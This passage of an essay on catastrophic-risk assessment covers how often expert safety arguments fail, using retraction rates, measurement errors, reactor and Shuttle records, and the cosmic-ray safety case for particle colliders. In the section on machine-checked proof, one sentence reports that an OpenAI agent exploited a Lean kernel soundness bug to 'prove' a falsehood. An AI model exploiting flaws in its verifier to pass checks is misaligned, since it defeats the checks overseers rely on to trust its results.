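Richard Yetter-Chappell, one of the philosophers Thorstad criticises, answered that the carols are far less credible than the scenarios in dispute, and that his own percentages only illustrated how expected value works. Both have a point. Thorstad's counting argument works well against elaborate stories with many equally good rivals. It is weaker when a question has two possible answers and known physics has not settled it, as with Teller's worry in 1942. A disaster that requires several unlikely facts about nature to hold at once should be assigned a lower probability, but how much lower depends on the facts.

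A better way to judge P(X | ¬A) is to ask what kind of failure would have to occur. Many errors would leave the conclusion intact. A small error in the 1946 report would only have reduced its safety margin, and overturning its conclusion would have taken an error larger than the margin and in the dangerous direction. Castle Bravo's designers underestimated their bomb's yield by a factor of two to four, which a generous margin would have covered. But the margin would be no guide if the theory had left out a whole process. An assessor who counts every error as an argument failure should accept a fairly high P(¬A) and a low P(X | ¬A), while one who counts only errors big enough to overturn the conclusion should accept the reverse. Taking the high value from each definition would exaggerate the risk. Using a retraction rate for P(¬A) alongside a P(X | ¬A) that only a serious failure would justify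 comes close to doing that.

Independent evidence also matters because it can lower P(X | ¬A), the probability of the catastrophe if the first argument fails. That probability may be very small if a second argument still holds.

Someone can still defend a very low risk figure, but must say how unlikely disaster would be if the argument for that figure failed. Claiming a risk of 10⁻¹⁵ from an argument with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing also means claiming that, if the argument failed, the chance of disaster would be at most 10⁻¹². Ord and colleagues thought we have very little idea what that chance should be for a collider, and that anyone proposing a low value needed to give a substantive argument for it. Thorstad would ask the same of anyone proposing a high value. Where neither side has such an argument, the assessment leaves the risk somewhere between the figures those two values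 imply, which may differ by a factor of a billion. The chance that an argument fails is easier to estimate, because people have long made confident estimates and others have counted how often they were wrong.

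## How often confident estimates have been wrong

Nobody keeps a record of which safety assessments proved right or wrong, so researchers must estimate how often their arguments fail from a reference class, a set of comparable cases with known outcomes. They usually use published papers, physical measurements or engineering forecasts. The resulting error rates range from about one in 10,000 to one in three, mostly because researchers count different things as errors.

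### Retracted papers

Ord and colleagues based the one-in-a-thousand chance of failure in their example on how often journals retract, or formally withdraw, papers. They relied on a 2007 study by Cokol, Iossifov and colleagues, which found that journals had retracted about 6.3 in every 100,000 papers in MEDLINE, a database of biomedical research. Obscure journals attract fewer critical readers, so Cokol's team modelled how many papers would be retracted if every journal faced as much scrutiny as the top ones. They estimated between one in 1,000 and one in 100.

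The raw rate has since climbed to the bottom of that range. *Characteristics of retracted research papers before and during the COVID-19 pandemic* counted 14,717 retractions among the 24.5 million papers that PubMed, a larger biomedical index, listed between 1999 and 2022, or 6 in 10,000. In *The Retraction Epidemic in Science Across Publishers, Fields, and Countries*, Venturini, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) examined 107 million papers from all fields and found that journals had retracted 0.12% of those published in 2021, and that the share had doubled about every 5.6 years since 1992.

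Much of the growth in retractions has little to do with honest mistakes, so it is weaker confirmation of the 2007 model than it looks. Of 395 MEDLINE retractions between 1982 and 2002, *Retractions in the research literature* classed 27.1% as misconduct. *Research integrity within systematic reviews* cites other studies that put the share at about two-thirds, and argues that it is now almost certainly higher. Retraction Watch, which tracks retractions, told the US Congress in April 2026 that retractions spiked around 2023 because one publisher, Wiley, withdrew about 11,000 papers after buying the Hindawi journals. If misconduct explains two-thirds of the 0.12%, only about one paper in 2,500 is retracted for honest error.

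The retraction rate also depends heavily on a paper's country of origin. Venturini and colleagues found that Chinese and Indian papers had about 4.5 times the world rate and American papers about a fifth of it. Honest mistakes are unlikely to vary by a factor of 20 between countries, so most of the gap probably comes from fraud, career incentives and editorial habits. Retraction Watch treats the rising rate as progress because journals are correcting more of the record, though still too slowly and too rarely. But a researcher's blog post, *Retraction data are still useless* (2026), supposes that between 40% and 80% of the papers journals have not retracted are unreliable. If so, we can infer almost nothing about those papers from a retraction rate of 0.2%.

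### Mistakes that stay in print

Researchers who check papers directly find errors in far more of them than journals retract. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to search 2,500 papers from three leading AI venues for objective mistakes, such as a wrong formula or a miscalculated table entry. It flagged at least one in 99.2% of the papers, and an average of 4.7 per paper. Depending on the venue, 24% to 36% of papers had a mistake that could change a result, alter its interpretation or seriously confuse a reader.

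People reviewed 316 of the mistakes the checker flagged and confirmed 263, or 83%. The researchers also planted 90 mistakes in copies of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of those, so it probably misses more errors than it wrongly reports. But a mistake can count as "substantive" without overturning a paper's argument. One confirmed example was a paper that said a dataset held 30 million pairs of items when it held about 0.3 million, which could mislead a reader.

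Automated checks of mathematics papers have found lower error rates. *From Euler to Today* (2025), which covers more than 37,000 papers, reports errors in 11.4% of those on dynamical systems and 9.6% of those on numerical analysis. These figures may be unreliable, because the abstract calls category theory's 6.1% the lowest rate but also gives 3.6% for geometric topology.

Ord and colleagues based their estimate of how often risk analysts make arithmetic mistakes on hospitals, where a wrong dose can kill and staff have every reason to be careful. The studies they reviewed found mistakes in a median of about 5% of drug administrations, and 15% to 40% of those mistakes concerned the dose, so the dose was wrong 1% to 2% of the time. They assumed that risk analysts do better, though not by many orders of magnitude, and estimated one mistake per thousand simple calculations. That figure is a guess,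 but even a rate that low can matter in a long assessment, which contains many calculations.

Some mistakes go undetected because nobody works in the conditions that would expose them. Ord and colleagues give the example of a search routine in Java's standard libraries, which had a bug that went unnoticed for nine years because it appeared only with very large lists. Catastrophe assessments often apply familiar formulas and code to extreme conditions, and ordinary use would not have revealed faults that appear only in those conditions.

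### What machine-checked proof removes

Software can now remove most errors of calculation. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a mathematician writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules. *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) describes a case in which a mathematician asked GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, to translate his paper into Lean. By the second day the work had exposed gaps in two of his arguments that several independent AI reviews had missed, and the model repaired them. *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean* (2026) reports that the method also exposed a non-trivial error in a published physics paper on the stability of a theory with two Higgs fields, and describes this as probably the first such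 discovery in research-level physics.

*Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026), an audit of the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, separates the proof itself from the questions of whether the checking software is sound and whether the formal statement means what people intended. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) recounts how the developers of Lean, the checking software, fixed one bug in its kernel and later three more soundness problems, one of which an OpenAI agent had used to "prove" a falsehood. Running the same proof through an independent checker guards against most such faults.

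*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) explains that a kernel certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement. It therefore cannot detect whether somebody has formalised the wrong claim. In the equidistribution case, a comparison with the manuscript on the tenth day showed that two branches of the main theorem still relied on assumptions that the paper did not make. More work removed those assumptions.

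Assessing a physical risk involves a further step, which is to represent the physical system mathematically. *AxQM* (2026), a test of formal proof in quantum mechanics, points out that physics texts often do not distinguish physical objects from the mathematical objects that model them. A proof assistant cannot check, even in principle, that the mathematical objects represent the physical ones. A theorem about a model of a reactor applies to the reactor only if the model includes everything the reactor can do, and engineers have to establish that by studying the reactor.

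Machine checking improves only the calculation in an argument, not the theory or the model. If each of the three has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, perfect calculation reduces the total chance of failure from about 0.3% to 0.2%.

### Missing physics

The hydrogen bomb Castle Bravo released 15 megatons instead of the expected 4 to 8 because its designers made a wrong assumption about its fuel, which perfect arithmetic would not have corrected. About 40% of the lithium in the fuel was lithium-6, and the rest was lithium-7. Neutrons turn lithium-6 into tritium, which fuses with deuterium and releases energy. The designers treated lithium-7 as almost inert, but the fastest neutrons in the explosion split it as well. Each split produced more tritium and left a neutron free to cause further reactions.

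The same mistake led the laboratory to underestimate Castle Romeo, which it exploded later the same month. The original prediction was 4 megatons, and the yield was 11. The people who made this model error were leading specialists in a hard science, and they knew that the stakes were high.

Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age, 20 to 40 million years, is the usual example of a theory failure. He assumed that the planet began molten and cooled by conduction, and calculated how long the increase in temperature with depth would take to fall to its present value. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, more than a hundred times his upper limit.

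Kelvin's theory left out radioactive heat, which he did not know about, but this only partly explains his error. In 1895 John Perry, a former assistant of Kelvin's, objected that heat might move much more easily deep inside the Earth than Kelvin had assumed, which would allow an age of billions of years without new physics. Geophysicists have since concluded that this assumption in Kelvin's model was the more important error, because adding radioactive heat to the model would hardly have changed his answer.

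Kelvin's estimate of the Sun's age is a clearer example of an error caused by a wrong theory. Nobody knew about nuclear fusion, so he assumed that the Sun shone because it was slowly contracting under gravity, which also gave an age of tens of millions of years. His two arguments seemed separate and roughly agreed, but both were wrong by a factor of about a hundred.

### Physical constants and their error bars

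Physicists publish an uncertainty with each measurement, and other physicists later measure the same quantity again, so we can count how often confident scientists were wrong, and by how much. In 1986 Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff did this for fundamental constants such as the speed of light. They counted new results that lay more than 2.3 reported standard deviations from the old value. If errors followed the normal distribution (the bell curve), 2% of results would be that far away. The actual share was between about 10% and 40% (Hammitt and Shlyakhter, 1999, *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*).

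Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, extended the test to 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities in physics, medicine and comparisons between laboratories. He took pairs of measurements of the same quantity, *x*₁ ± *u*₁ and *x*₂ ± *u*₂, and calculated

*z* = |*x*₁ − *x*₂| ÷ √(*u*₁² + *u*₂²),

which is their disagreement in units of their combined uncertainty. He also examined a small separate set of seven fundamental constants.

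| Measurements | Chance that *z* exceeds 2 | Exceeds 5 | Exceeds 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If errors were normal | 0.046 | 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.5 × 10⁻²³ |
| Medical research | 0.18 | 0.020 | 0.003 |
| Particle physics | 0.16 | 0.024 | 0.004 |
| Nuclear physics | 0.16 | 0.033 | 0.009 |
| Fundamental constants | 0.22 | 0.078 | 0.029 |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.042 |

For constants, disagreements beyond two units of uncertainty are about five times as common as a normal curve predicts, and those beyond five units are more than 100,000 times as common. The error bars are therefore a fair guide to ordinary errors but a terrible one to extreme errors. An assessor who uses a normal curve to conclude that a dangerous value has a one-in-a-million chance is relying on the part of the curve that fits worst.

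Careful people made some of the largest errors. In 1996 Germany's national measurement institute published a value for Newton's gravitational constant that was 50 standard deviations from the accepted one. The cause, a plausible but false assumption about one component, took eight years to find. A mistake in a theoretical calculation accounted for a shift of 6.5 standard deviations in the fine-structure constant, which measures the strength of electromagnetism. The best record in Bailey's data came from six leading national laboratories comparing physical standards such as length and mass. Even for results that consistent, he expects about one in a thousand to miss by more than five standard deviations.

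Bailey thinks these figures may understate the problem, because measurements can agree and all be wrong. Between 1935 and 1941, measurements of the speed of light converged on a value 17 kilometres per second below the modern one. In his own data, physicists' results are closer together when published at about the same time, which suggests that the physicists share methods or expectations.

Direct judgements have a similar record. Hammitt and Shlyakhter report that when experts or lay people give a range they are 98% sure contains some quantity, the true value typically falls outside it 20% to 45% of the time. Weather forecasters are an exception. They forecast many similar events and soon find out whether they were right, so they can correct themselves. Engineers who estimate the probability of a rare disaster seldom get such feedback.

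### Nuclear reactors and the Space Shuttle

The first full attempt to calculate the risk of a reactor accident was the *Reactor Safety Study*, which a team under Norman Rasmussen completed for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975. The team listed faults that could start an accident, traced how safety systems might then fail, and combined the probabilities. They estimated the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but judged its error bounds "greatly understated". In March 1979 the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted.

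By the time of the Fukushima Daiichi accident in 2011, the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years. At Rasmussen's rate, 0.7 cores would have melted in that time. There had been at least five severe meltdowns, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is one in 2,900 reactor-years, or about seven times the predicted rate. If we count Fukushima as a single accident, the rate is about four times the prediction. The three meltdowns there were a common-cause failure, because one tsunami flooded the power supplies that all three reactors needed for cooling.

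This comparison is rough because Rasmussen's team studied two American reactors, and Chernobyl had a very different design. American water-cooled power reactors have run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years with one core melt, compared with the 0.25 the study would predict. If the prediction were exactly right, the chance of at least one melt would still be 22%, so the American record doesn't refute it. Even the world record suggests an error of less than a factor of ten.

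Nuclear accidents can also be worse than a melted core, and the probabilities of those accidents are harder to test. Bailey cites research in which the frequency of nuclear accidents above a given severity is inversely proportional to that severity raised to the power 0.7. By that rule, accidents ten times as severe are only about five times rarer. Extrapolating from small accidents with a normal curve would make the largest ones look far less likely than this rule implies.

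Estimates of the chance of losing a Space Shuttle differed by a factor of up to 1,000. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of *Challenger* in 1986, on the programme's 25th flight. He found that working engineers put the chance at around one in 100 per flight, while managers' figures went as low as one in 100,000. At that rate, he observed, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

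The shuttle fleet flew 135 missions before NASA retired it in 2011, and two of them, or about one in 68, ended in the loss of the vehicle and crew. Two losses are too few to measure the rate precisely, but they are enough to choose between the estimates. If the managers' estimate had been right, the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been about one in a million.

The two groups had reasoned differently. Feynman cited nearly 2,900 launches of solid-fuel rockets, of which 121 had failed, or about one in 24. Better parts and inspection might reduce that rate several times over, to roughly the engineers' figure. NASA instead argued in one document that because the shuttle carried people, the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to one or that it ought to be.

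### Alarms that proved false

Experts have also predicted harms that never came. In a chapter for the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that critics had called false alarms, in which governments supposedly regulated a harmless product or activity. Hansen and Tickner agreed with the critics in only four: the American response to swine flu in 1976, the artificial sweetener saccharin, food irradiation, and the maize disease southern corn leaf blight. In most of the others, they judged that the risk was real, that scientists had not yet settled the question, or that no regulation had followed.

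The swine flu case shows that a false alarm can do harm. After an outbreak at a New Jersey army base killed one soldier, the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a pandemic that never arrived. Doctors linked the vaccine to several hundred cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease that can cause paralysis.

Four out of 88 does not measure how often alarms turn out to be false, because Hansen and Tickner began with cases that critics had already selected. Calculating that rate would require a list of all alarms, including the many that faded before any government acted. Hansen and Tickner also wrote for a publication that favours early precaution, and some critics would count a ban on a product whose danger remains unproven as a false alarm. The chapter does establish that many of the standard examples of needless panic are poor examples.

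Every alarm about a technological disaster that would kill everyone has been false where the outcome is known, including Teller's worry that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. This is weaker evidence against such alarms than it seems, because nobody would have survived to record a correct one.

### Applying these rates to a safety assessment

Castle Bravo, Kelvin and *Challenger* are famous because something went wrong. Writers on risk rarely collect successful predictions, such as bomb tests that gave the expected yield, so the famous cases show how experts fail but not how often. Counts of retractions and measurement errors avoid this problem because they cover whole populations of work, but hardly any of that work was a safety review.

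A safety review may be more reliable than an ordinary paper because it usually has more authors and attracts hostile readers. But it also deals with conditions nobody has tested, and the people who commission it often want a reassuring answer, which may make it less reliable. Nobody has checked enough safety reviews for errors to say which effect is larger, though critics have found errors in some assessments of colliders and pathogen research.

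An error in an argument also seldom means that the feared event happens. The wrong value for Newton's constant hurt nobody, and the Castle Bravo bomb did not ignite the atmosphere even though its designers badly misjudged its nuclear reactions. These records help estimate P(¬A), the chance that an argument fails, but provide almost no information about P(X | ¬A), the chance of catastrophe if it fails.

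The rate used for P(¬A) should be the rate of errors that would reverse the conclusion. A third is far too high, since most of the mistakes that Bianchi and colleagues counted would not do that. The retraction rate for honest error is probably too low, because journals miss so many errors. Ord and colleagues' range of one in 1,000 to one in 100 is a reasonable guess for an ordinary paper, and a team that has had outsiders repeat its work might justify a lower figure. But someone who claims a one-in-a-million chance of error for a new argument about untested physics is claiming to be about a thousand times more reliable than the best national laboratories are at avoiding gross errors in measuring length and mass.

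## Particle colliders and the evidence from cosmic rays

Particle colliders are unusual among suspected catastrophic risks because similar collisions already happen in nature. A collider accelerates two beams of particles to nearly the speed of light and collides them. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been hitting planets, stars and one another for billions of years, some with far more energy than any collider can supply. The cosmic-ray argument is that colliders are safe because none of these natural collisions has caused a visible disaster. Physicists have used it to defend the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven and the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN.

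*The Black Hole Case* (Johnson 2009) traces the RHIC debate to the July 1999 issue of *Scientific American*, in which a reader asked whether the machine might create black holes. The magazine printed a reply by the physicist Frank Wilczek, who dismissed that possibility but added that RHIC might produce strangelets, lumps of a hypothetical new form of matter. He thought a strangelet disaster implausible, but newspapers covered the story. Brookhaven's director then asked four physicists, including Wilczek, for a safety report.

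### Three feared mechanisms

Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, considered vacuum decay, strangelets and black holes.

In modern physics, empty space has its own structure and energy. If our vacuum is not in its lowest possible energy state, a violent enough disturbance might trigger vacuum decay by tipping a small region into a lower one. That region would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

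Strangelets would consist of strange matter, which would contain many strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks found in ordinary nuclei. Some theorists have suggested that strange matter might be more stable than ordinary nuclei. A negatively charged strangelet would attract a positively charged nucleus and absorb it. It would then capture electrons until it was negative again, and repeat the process until it had converted the whole Earth into strange matter. A positively charged strangelet would repel nuclei and do no harm in ordinary matter.

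A microscopic black hole might swallow the Earth if it survived and grew. RHIC could not make one under ordinary gravity. Jaffe and colleagues assumed that all the energy of a collision went into the smallest volume the colliding nuclei could occupy, and found that gravity would still be about 10²² times too weak to form a black hole.

### From a count of collisions to a bound

In 1983, Piet Hut and Martin Rees first used cosmic rays to quantify the risk of vacuum decay. Suppose each collision has a probability *q* of causing a catastrophe. If *N* such collisions have occurred naturally, we should expect *Nq* catastrophes. None has happened, so *q* can't be much larger than 1/*N*. A collider that produces *n* collisions over its lifetime then has a total risk of at most about *n*/*N*.

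Jaffe and colleagues updated the count. About 10⁴⁷ collisions between iron nuclei at RHIC's energy have taken place in our past light cone, the region from which a bubble of new vacuum could already have reached us. RHIC's planners expected 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years, which gives

*p* < (2 × 10¹¹) ÷ 10⁴⁷ = 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

RHIC collides gold nuclei, which are much heavier than iron. Elements that heavy are about 100,000 times rarer than iron in cosmic rays, and both nuclei in a collision have to be heavy, so the number of such collisions falls by a factor of 10¹⁰. The bound becomes 2 × 10⁻²⁶, which is still far below any threshold Kent proposed.

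Dividing *n* by *N* gives a slightly low upper bound on the collider's risk. It sets *q* at the value for which we should expect one natural catastrophe, and at that value the chance of seeing none is still *e*⁻¹, or 37%. Kent pointed out in a 2015 note that a record of no catastrophes is not strong evidence against a risk that would produce such a record 37% of the time. Requiring 95% confidence multiplies the bound by three. That makes no difference at 10⁻²⁶, though it might matter for a bound that was only just low enough.

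The cosmic-ray argument works well for vacuum decay because a bubble of new vacuum would spread regardless of how fast the particles that made it were moving. It is harder to apply to strangelets and black holes, because their speed could matter. In a collider two beams meet head-on, so whatever they produce may be almost at rest. When a cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, the product carries on at great speed, and it may break up or fly straight through the body whose survival is supposed to show that such collisions are safe.

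### The theoretical case against strangelets

Jaffe and colleagues argued mainly from theory. They listed four conditions that would have to hold for a disaster to happen. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk without the pressure found inside a neutron star. Small lumps of it would have to last long enough to do damage. Its stable form would have to be negatively charged, and a heavy-ion collision would have to be able to make it.

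They thought the fourth condition the least plausible. Strangelets would be cold, dense objects held together by modest forces, and a collision between gold nuclei is extremely hot, so making one would be like producing an ice cube in a furnace. They also made a numerical estimate from experiments at the AGS, an older and less powerful Brookhaven accelerator. In those experiments, each extra proton or neutron that joined a clump of particles made the clump about 50 times rarer. They assumed a further factor of five for each strange quark. A dangerous strangelet with the mass of 20 protons and a charge of −1 would need 22 strange quarks. Starting from a clump of two, which forms easily, its probability is about

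0.02¹⁸ × 0.2²² ≈ 10⁻⁴⁶

per collision, or 2 × 10⁻³⁵ over RHIC's lifetime. They considered even this a large overestimate, because it assumes that the particles, once together, always rearrange themselves into strange matter.

This estimate extends a pattern measured for small clumps to objects nobody has seen. Experiments at the AGS and at CERN had looked for strangelets and found none, but could rule out only rates above roughly one in a billion collisions. For lower rates, the estimate depends on the pattern continuing.

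Jaffe and colleagues also argued that a disaster would require several independent arguments to be wrong at once. The arguments are only partly independent, because they all draw on quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that binds quarks. The theory was well established, but the reviewers admitted that they could calculate complicated phenomena from it only imperfectly. They proposed trusting it only where it suggested a safety margin of many powers of ten, but no margin protects against a process that the calculations leave out.

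### The Moon and the supernovae

"Review of Speculative 'Disaster Scenarios' at RHIC" uses evidence from the Moon to avoid relying on theory alone. The Moon has no atmosphere, so cosmic rays strike its surface directly, and the surface contains iron. If one of those collisions had made a dangerous strangelet that came to rest there, the Moon would now be strange matter.

The strength of the evidence from the Moon's survival depends on which lunar collisions resemble those at RHIC, and Jaffe and colleagues considered four possibilities. Because a fast strangelet would probably break up in the lunar soil, they assumed a range of speeds and divided every count by a million. "Gold" here stands for all the very heavy elements.

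| Lunar collisions taken as equivalent | Number in 5 billion years | Number after allowing for break-up | Bound on RHIC's lifetime risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, AGS energies | 10²⁸ | 10²² | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| "Gold" on iron, AGS energies | 10²³ | 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Iron on iron, RHIC energies | 2 × 10²² | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| "Gold" on iron, RHIC energies | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10¹¹ | 1 (no limit) |

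The bound weakens as the natural collisions become more similar to RHIC's. Jaffe and colleagues preferred the first row because they believed lower energies are better for producing strangelets and iron is heavy enough to substitute for gold. Requiring RHIC's energy but accepting iron gives a bound of 10⁻⁵, or 60,000 expected deaths.

Arnon Dar, Álvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz, theorists at CERN, wanted an argument that did not depend on what happens to fast strangelets. They assumed that collisions produce strangelets only at rest relative to the centre of the collision. This is the worst case for the lunar argument, because every strangelet made on the Moon would then be moving fast and would break up. So they considered cosmic rays that collide nearly head-on in open space. Strangelets from those collisions would drift slowly, and gas clouds forming new stars would sweep them up.

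If *q* is the chance that one collision makes a dangerous strangelet, they calculated that a typical star would collect about 10¹⁶*q* of them. A strangelet would convert its star into strange matter in an explosion resembling a supernova. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, so strangelets can't have destroyed many stars, and *q* must be below 10⁻¹⁹. Over RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions, the total risk is then at most 2 × 10⁻⁸, or one in 50 million, which Kent converted into 120 expected deaths. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in this same paper.

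Jaffe and colleagues thought Dar's group had been too cautious. If iron collisions and lower energies count, as in the first row of the table, the same method gives about 10⁻²¹. The choice of assumptions changes the supernova bound by a factor of more than a trillion, so the stronger figure is no more credible than the assumptions behind it.

### Loopholes and a withdrawn reassurance

Kent (2000) played devil's advocate in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, arguing that no bound comes from observation alone. Anyone who cites the Moon's survival to claim that a risk is below one in a million must be at least that confident in the assumptions connecting cosmic-ray collisions on the Moon to collisions in the collider. Physicists usually ignore a hypothesis with a 1% chance of being right, and science would be slow if they didn't, but a 1% chance of error is too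 large to ignore when the Earth is at stake.

He then looked for assumptions that might fail. The lunar bounds all vanish if only collisions between two very heavy nuclei make strangelets at a significant rate, whatever their speed. The supernova bound vanishes if strangelets live longer than about a millionth of a second but less than about a million years. A strangelet made at RHIC would then have time to stop in the surrounding material and begin to grow, but one made in space would decay long before it became part of a star. Strangelets might also react with hydrogen, the main ingredient of interstellar gas, to form something harmless, but grow when they met heavier nuclei on Earth. The kicks from successive reactions in space might also speed them up until they broke apart.

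Kent suggested that positively charged strangelets, which were supposed to be harmless, might also be dangerous. Deep inside the Sun, pressure would overcome the electrical repulsion between a positive strangelet and nearby nuclei, and the strangelet might start a runaway reaction. It would be very unlikely to reach the Sun unaided, but engineers do reuse detector parts, and some spacecraft fly towards the Sun, so a reused part could carry it there. Kent considered this risk small and thought careful handling of the material could manage it.

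A short lifetime would let strangelets escape the supernova bound but not the lunar one, because a strangelet at rest on the Moon would have as long to react as one at rest at the collider on Long Island. To escape both bounds, strangelets would need at least two properties, such as a short lifetime and a strong tendency to form more readily from gold. The two bounds together are therefore stronger than either alone, though nobody calculated by how much.

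Jaffe and colleagues accepted that the loopholes left no completely satisfactory limit based purely on observation. They replied that no limit is possible for anyone willing to allow "arbitrarily poor physics assumptions", and that removing a bound does not make a strangelet more likely. Both points are correct, because an upper bound of one on a probability gives no information, and a critic who offers only loopholes has not estimated a risk. But in replying this way, Jaffe and colleagues also concede that the safety case depends on judging which assumptions are poor, and this judgement comes from the theory that the natural evidence was supposed to support.

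In the first version of the reviewers' report, the lunar bounds were ten times weaker, and the reviewers described bounds of 10⁻⁴ and 2 × 10⁻⁵ as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Kent objected that no sane person would try to reassure the public with a one-in-10,000 bound on destroying the Earth. In 2015 he guessed at how four excellent physicists had come to write it. If disaster at RHIC were nearly certain, the Moon should have met about 10,000 dangerous strangelets, and its chance of surviving them would be *e*⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, so its survival overwhelmingly rules out a near-certain disaster. A number that small can seem to settle the whole question. But if the risk at RHIC is 10⁻⁴, the expected number of lunar strangelets falls to one and the Moon's chance of survival rises to 37%, so its survival is hardly any evidence against a risk of that size.

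Dar's group made a similar mistake when they wrote that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. Their bound on the risk is 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, which adds up to one over 500 million years, so it doesn't rule out a high probability that such a run would destroy the Earth.

After Kent's criticism, Jaffe and colleagues removed the reassuring phrases and stated that they would not try to decide what level of risk was acceptable. Kent thought this an adequate scientific correction. But he understood that the US government had authorised the experiment partly on the basis of the first version, and he was troubled that, as far as he knew, nobody had sought approval again. In April 2003 Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the uncorrected report. Kent's own paper mistakenly doubled one of the lunar bounds, an error he corrected only in 2015, after a query from Johnson.

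### The bias of surviving observers

In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a different flaw, an observer selection effect. Observers can only find themselves on planets that have survived, so they would see a long record of survival even if natural collisions destroyed planets quite often. We therefore can't infer from the Earth's survival that such disasters are rare.

Tegmark and Bostrom used the Earth's age to address the problem that observers can only find themselves on planets that have survived. If planets were often destroyed, most observers would live on planets that formed early in the universe's history, because fewer late-forming planets would survive long enough for life to develop. The Earth formed fairly late. Tegmark and Bostrom used a model of when planets formed to derive an upper limit on the rate of natural catastrophes. They combined this limit with Jaffe and colleagues'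 comparison of natural and artificial collisions, and concluded that accelerators carry a risk below 10⁻¹² a year.

This bound is much weaker than 2 × 10⁻²⁶, and the correction matters most for vacuum decay. A bubble of new vacuum would arrive at the same time as the light from it, so nobody could see it coming. The correction barely weakens the supernova bound, because astronomers would survive to count a star that exploded elsewhere in the galaxy. Its effect on the bound from the Moon is somewhere between the two, depending on how the Moon's conversion would affect life on Earth.

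Ord and colleagues stress that RHIC had been running for five years before anyone published this correction to its safety case. The corrected limit of 10⁻¹² also has weaknesses, because it depends on a complicated model of planet formation and on a disputed kind of reasoning about observers. *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* disputed this limit.

### Black holes return

Jaffe and colleagues had called a collider powerful enough to make black holes "a pipe dream". According to Johnson, that soon changed when two groups of theorists pointed out in 2001 that space might have extra dimensions, too small to notice, in which gravity is far stronger at short distances. If so, the LHC, then under construction, might make a black hole every second. One of the theorists was Steven Giddings of the University of California, Santa Barbara.

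A CERN panel addressed the new possibility in 2003 by appealing to Hawking radiation. Stephen Hawking had calculated in 1974 that black holes give off energy, and that the smallest do so fastest, so a microscopic one should vanish almost at once. The panel concluded that black holes presented no "conceivable risk". But nobody had observed Hawking radiation, and in 2004 William Unruh, whose earlier work had helped establish the idea, wrote with Ralf Schützhold that its existence for real black holes "remains an open question". Unruh later told the *New York Times* that physics would have to be very weird for black holes not to evaporate. CERN still needed a safety argument that covered black holes that did not evaporate.

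In *Astrophysical Implications of Hypothetical Stable TeV-Scale Black Holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) give three arguments that black holes produced in particle colliders would pose no significant risk. Each argument is meant to hold if the one before it fails.

The first layer of the argument is that a black hole made in a collider would decay. Besides Hawking's calculation, they cite the more general rule in quantum mechanics that an object will decay unless some conservation law forbids it. No such law would stop a black hole formed by two colliding quarks from turning back into ordinary particles. They expect this to take about 10⁻²⁷ seconds.

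The second layer of the argument is electric charge. If black holes are stable after all, most would form from charged quarks and would therefore carry a charge themselves. A charged object loses energy steadily as it passes through matter, even if it starts out very fast. The Earth would stop such black holes up to a mass of about 7 TeV (teraelectronvolts, the unit physicists use for collision energies), half the LHC's design energy of 14 TeV, and the Sun would stop much heavier ones. Cosmic rays would have left great numbers of these black holes in both bodies, and both have lasted for billions of years.

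The remaining case is a stable black hole that has lost its charge. A fast one would pass through the Earth and the Sun, so the fact that both have survived doesn't show that such black holes are harmless. The LHC might occasionally make one slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold it. The third layer addresses these slow black holes, first by calculating how fast they would grow and then by looking at denser stars.

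How fast a microscopic black hole would grow depends on the crossover radius, the distance at which the strong gravity of the extra dimensions gives way to ordinary gravity. The black hole is far smaller than an atom, and an atom is mostly empty space, so it can absorb matter quickly only if its strong gravity reaches well beyond its own surface. Giddings and Mangano found that if the crossover radius is below about 200 ångströms (an ångström, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, is roughly the size of an atom), the black hole would take billions of years to grow, longer than the Earth is likely to last. Above 200 ångströms this reassurance no longer holds, and with one or two extra dimensions the Earth might last only tens or hundreds of thousands of years.

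For those cases they used white dwarfs, the collapsed remains of stars, which are dense enough to stop even a fast neutral black hole. If the crossover radius were above about 15 ångströms, cosmic rays would have created black holes that consumed these stars in much less than their known ages of a billion years or more. The Earth is therefore safe above 15 ångströms because white dwarfs have survived, and below 200 because the black holes would grow slowly, with both arguments applying between those values.

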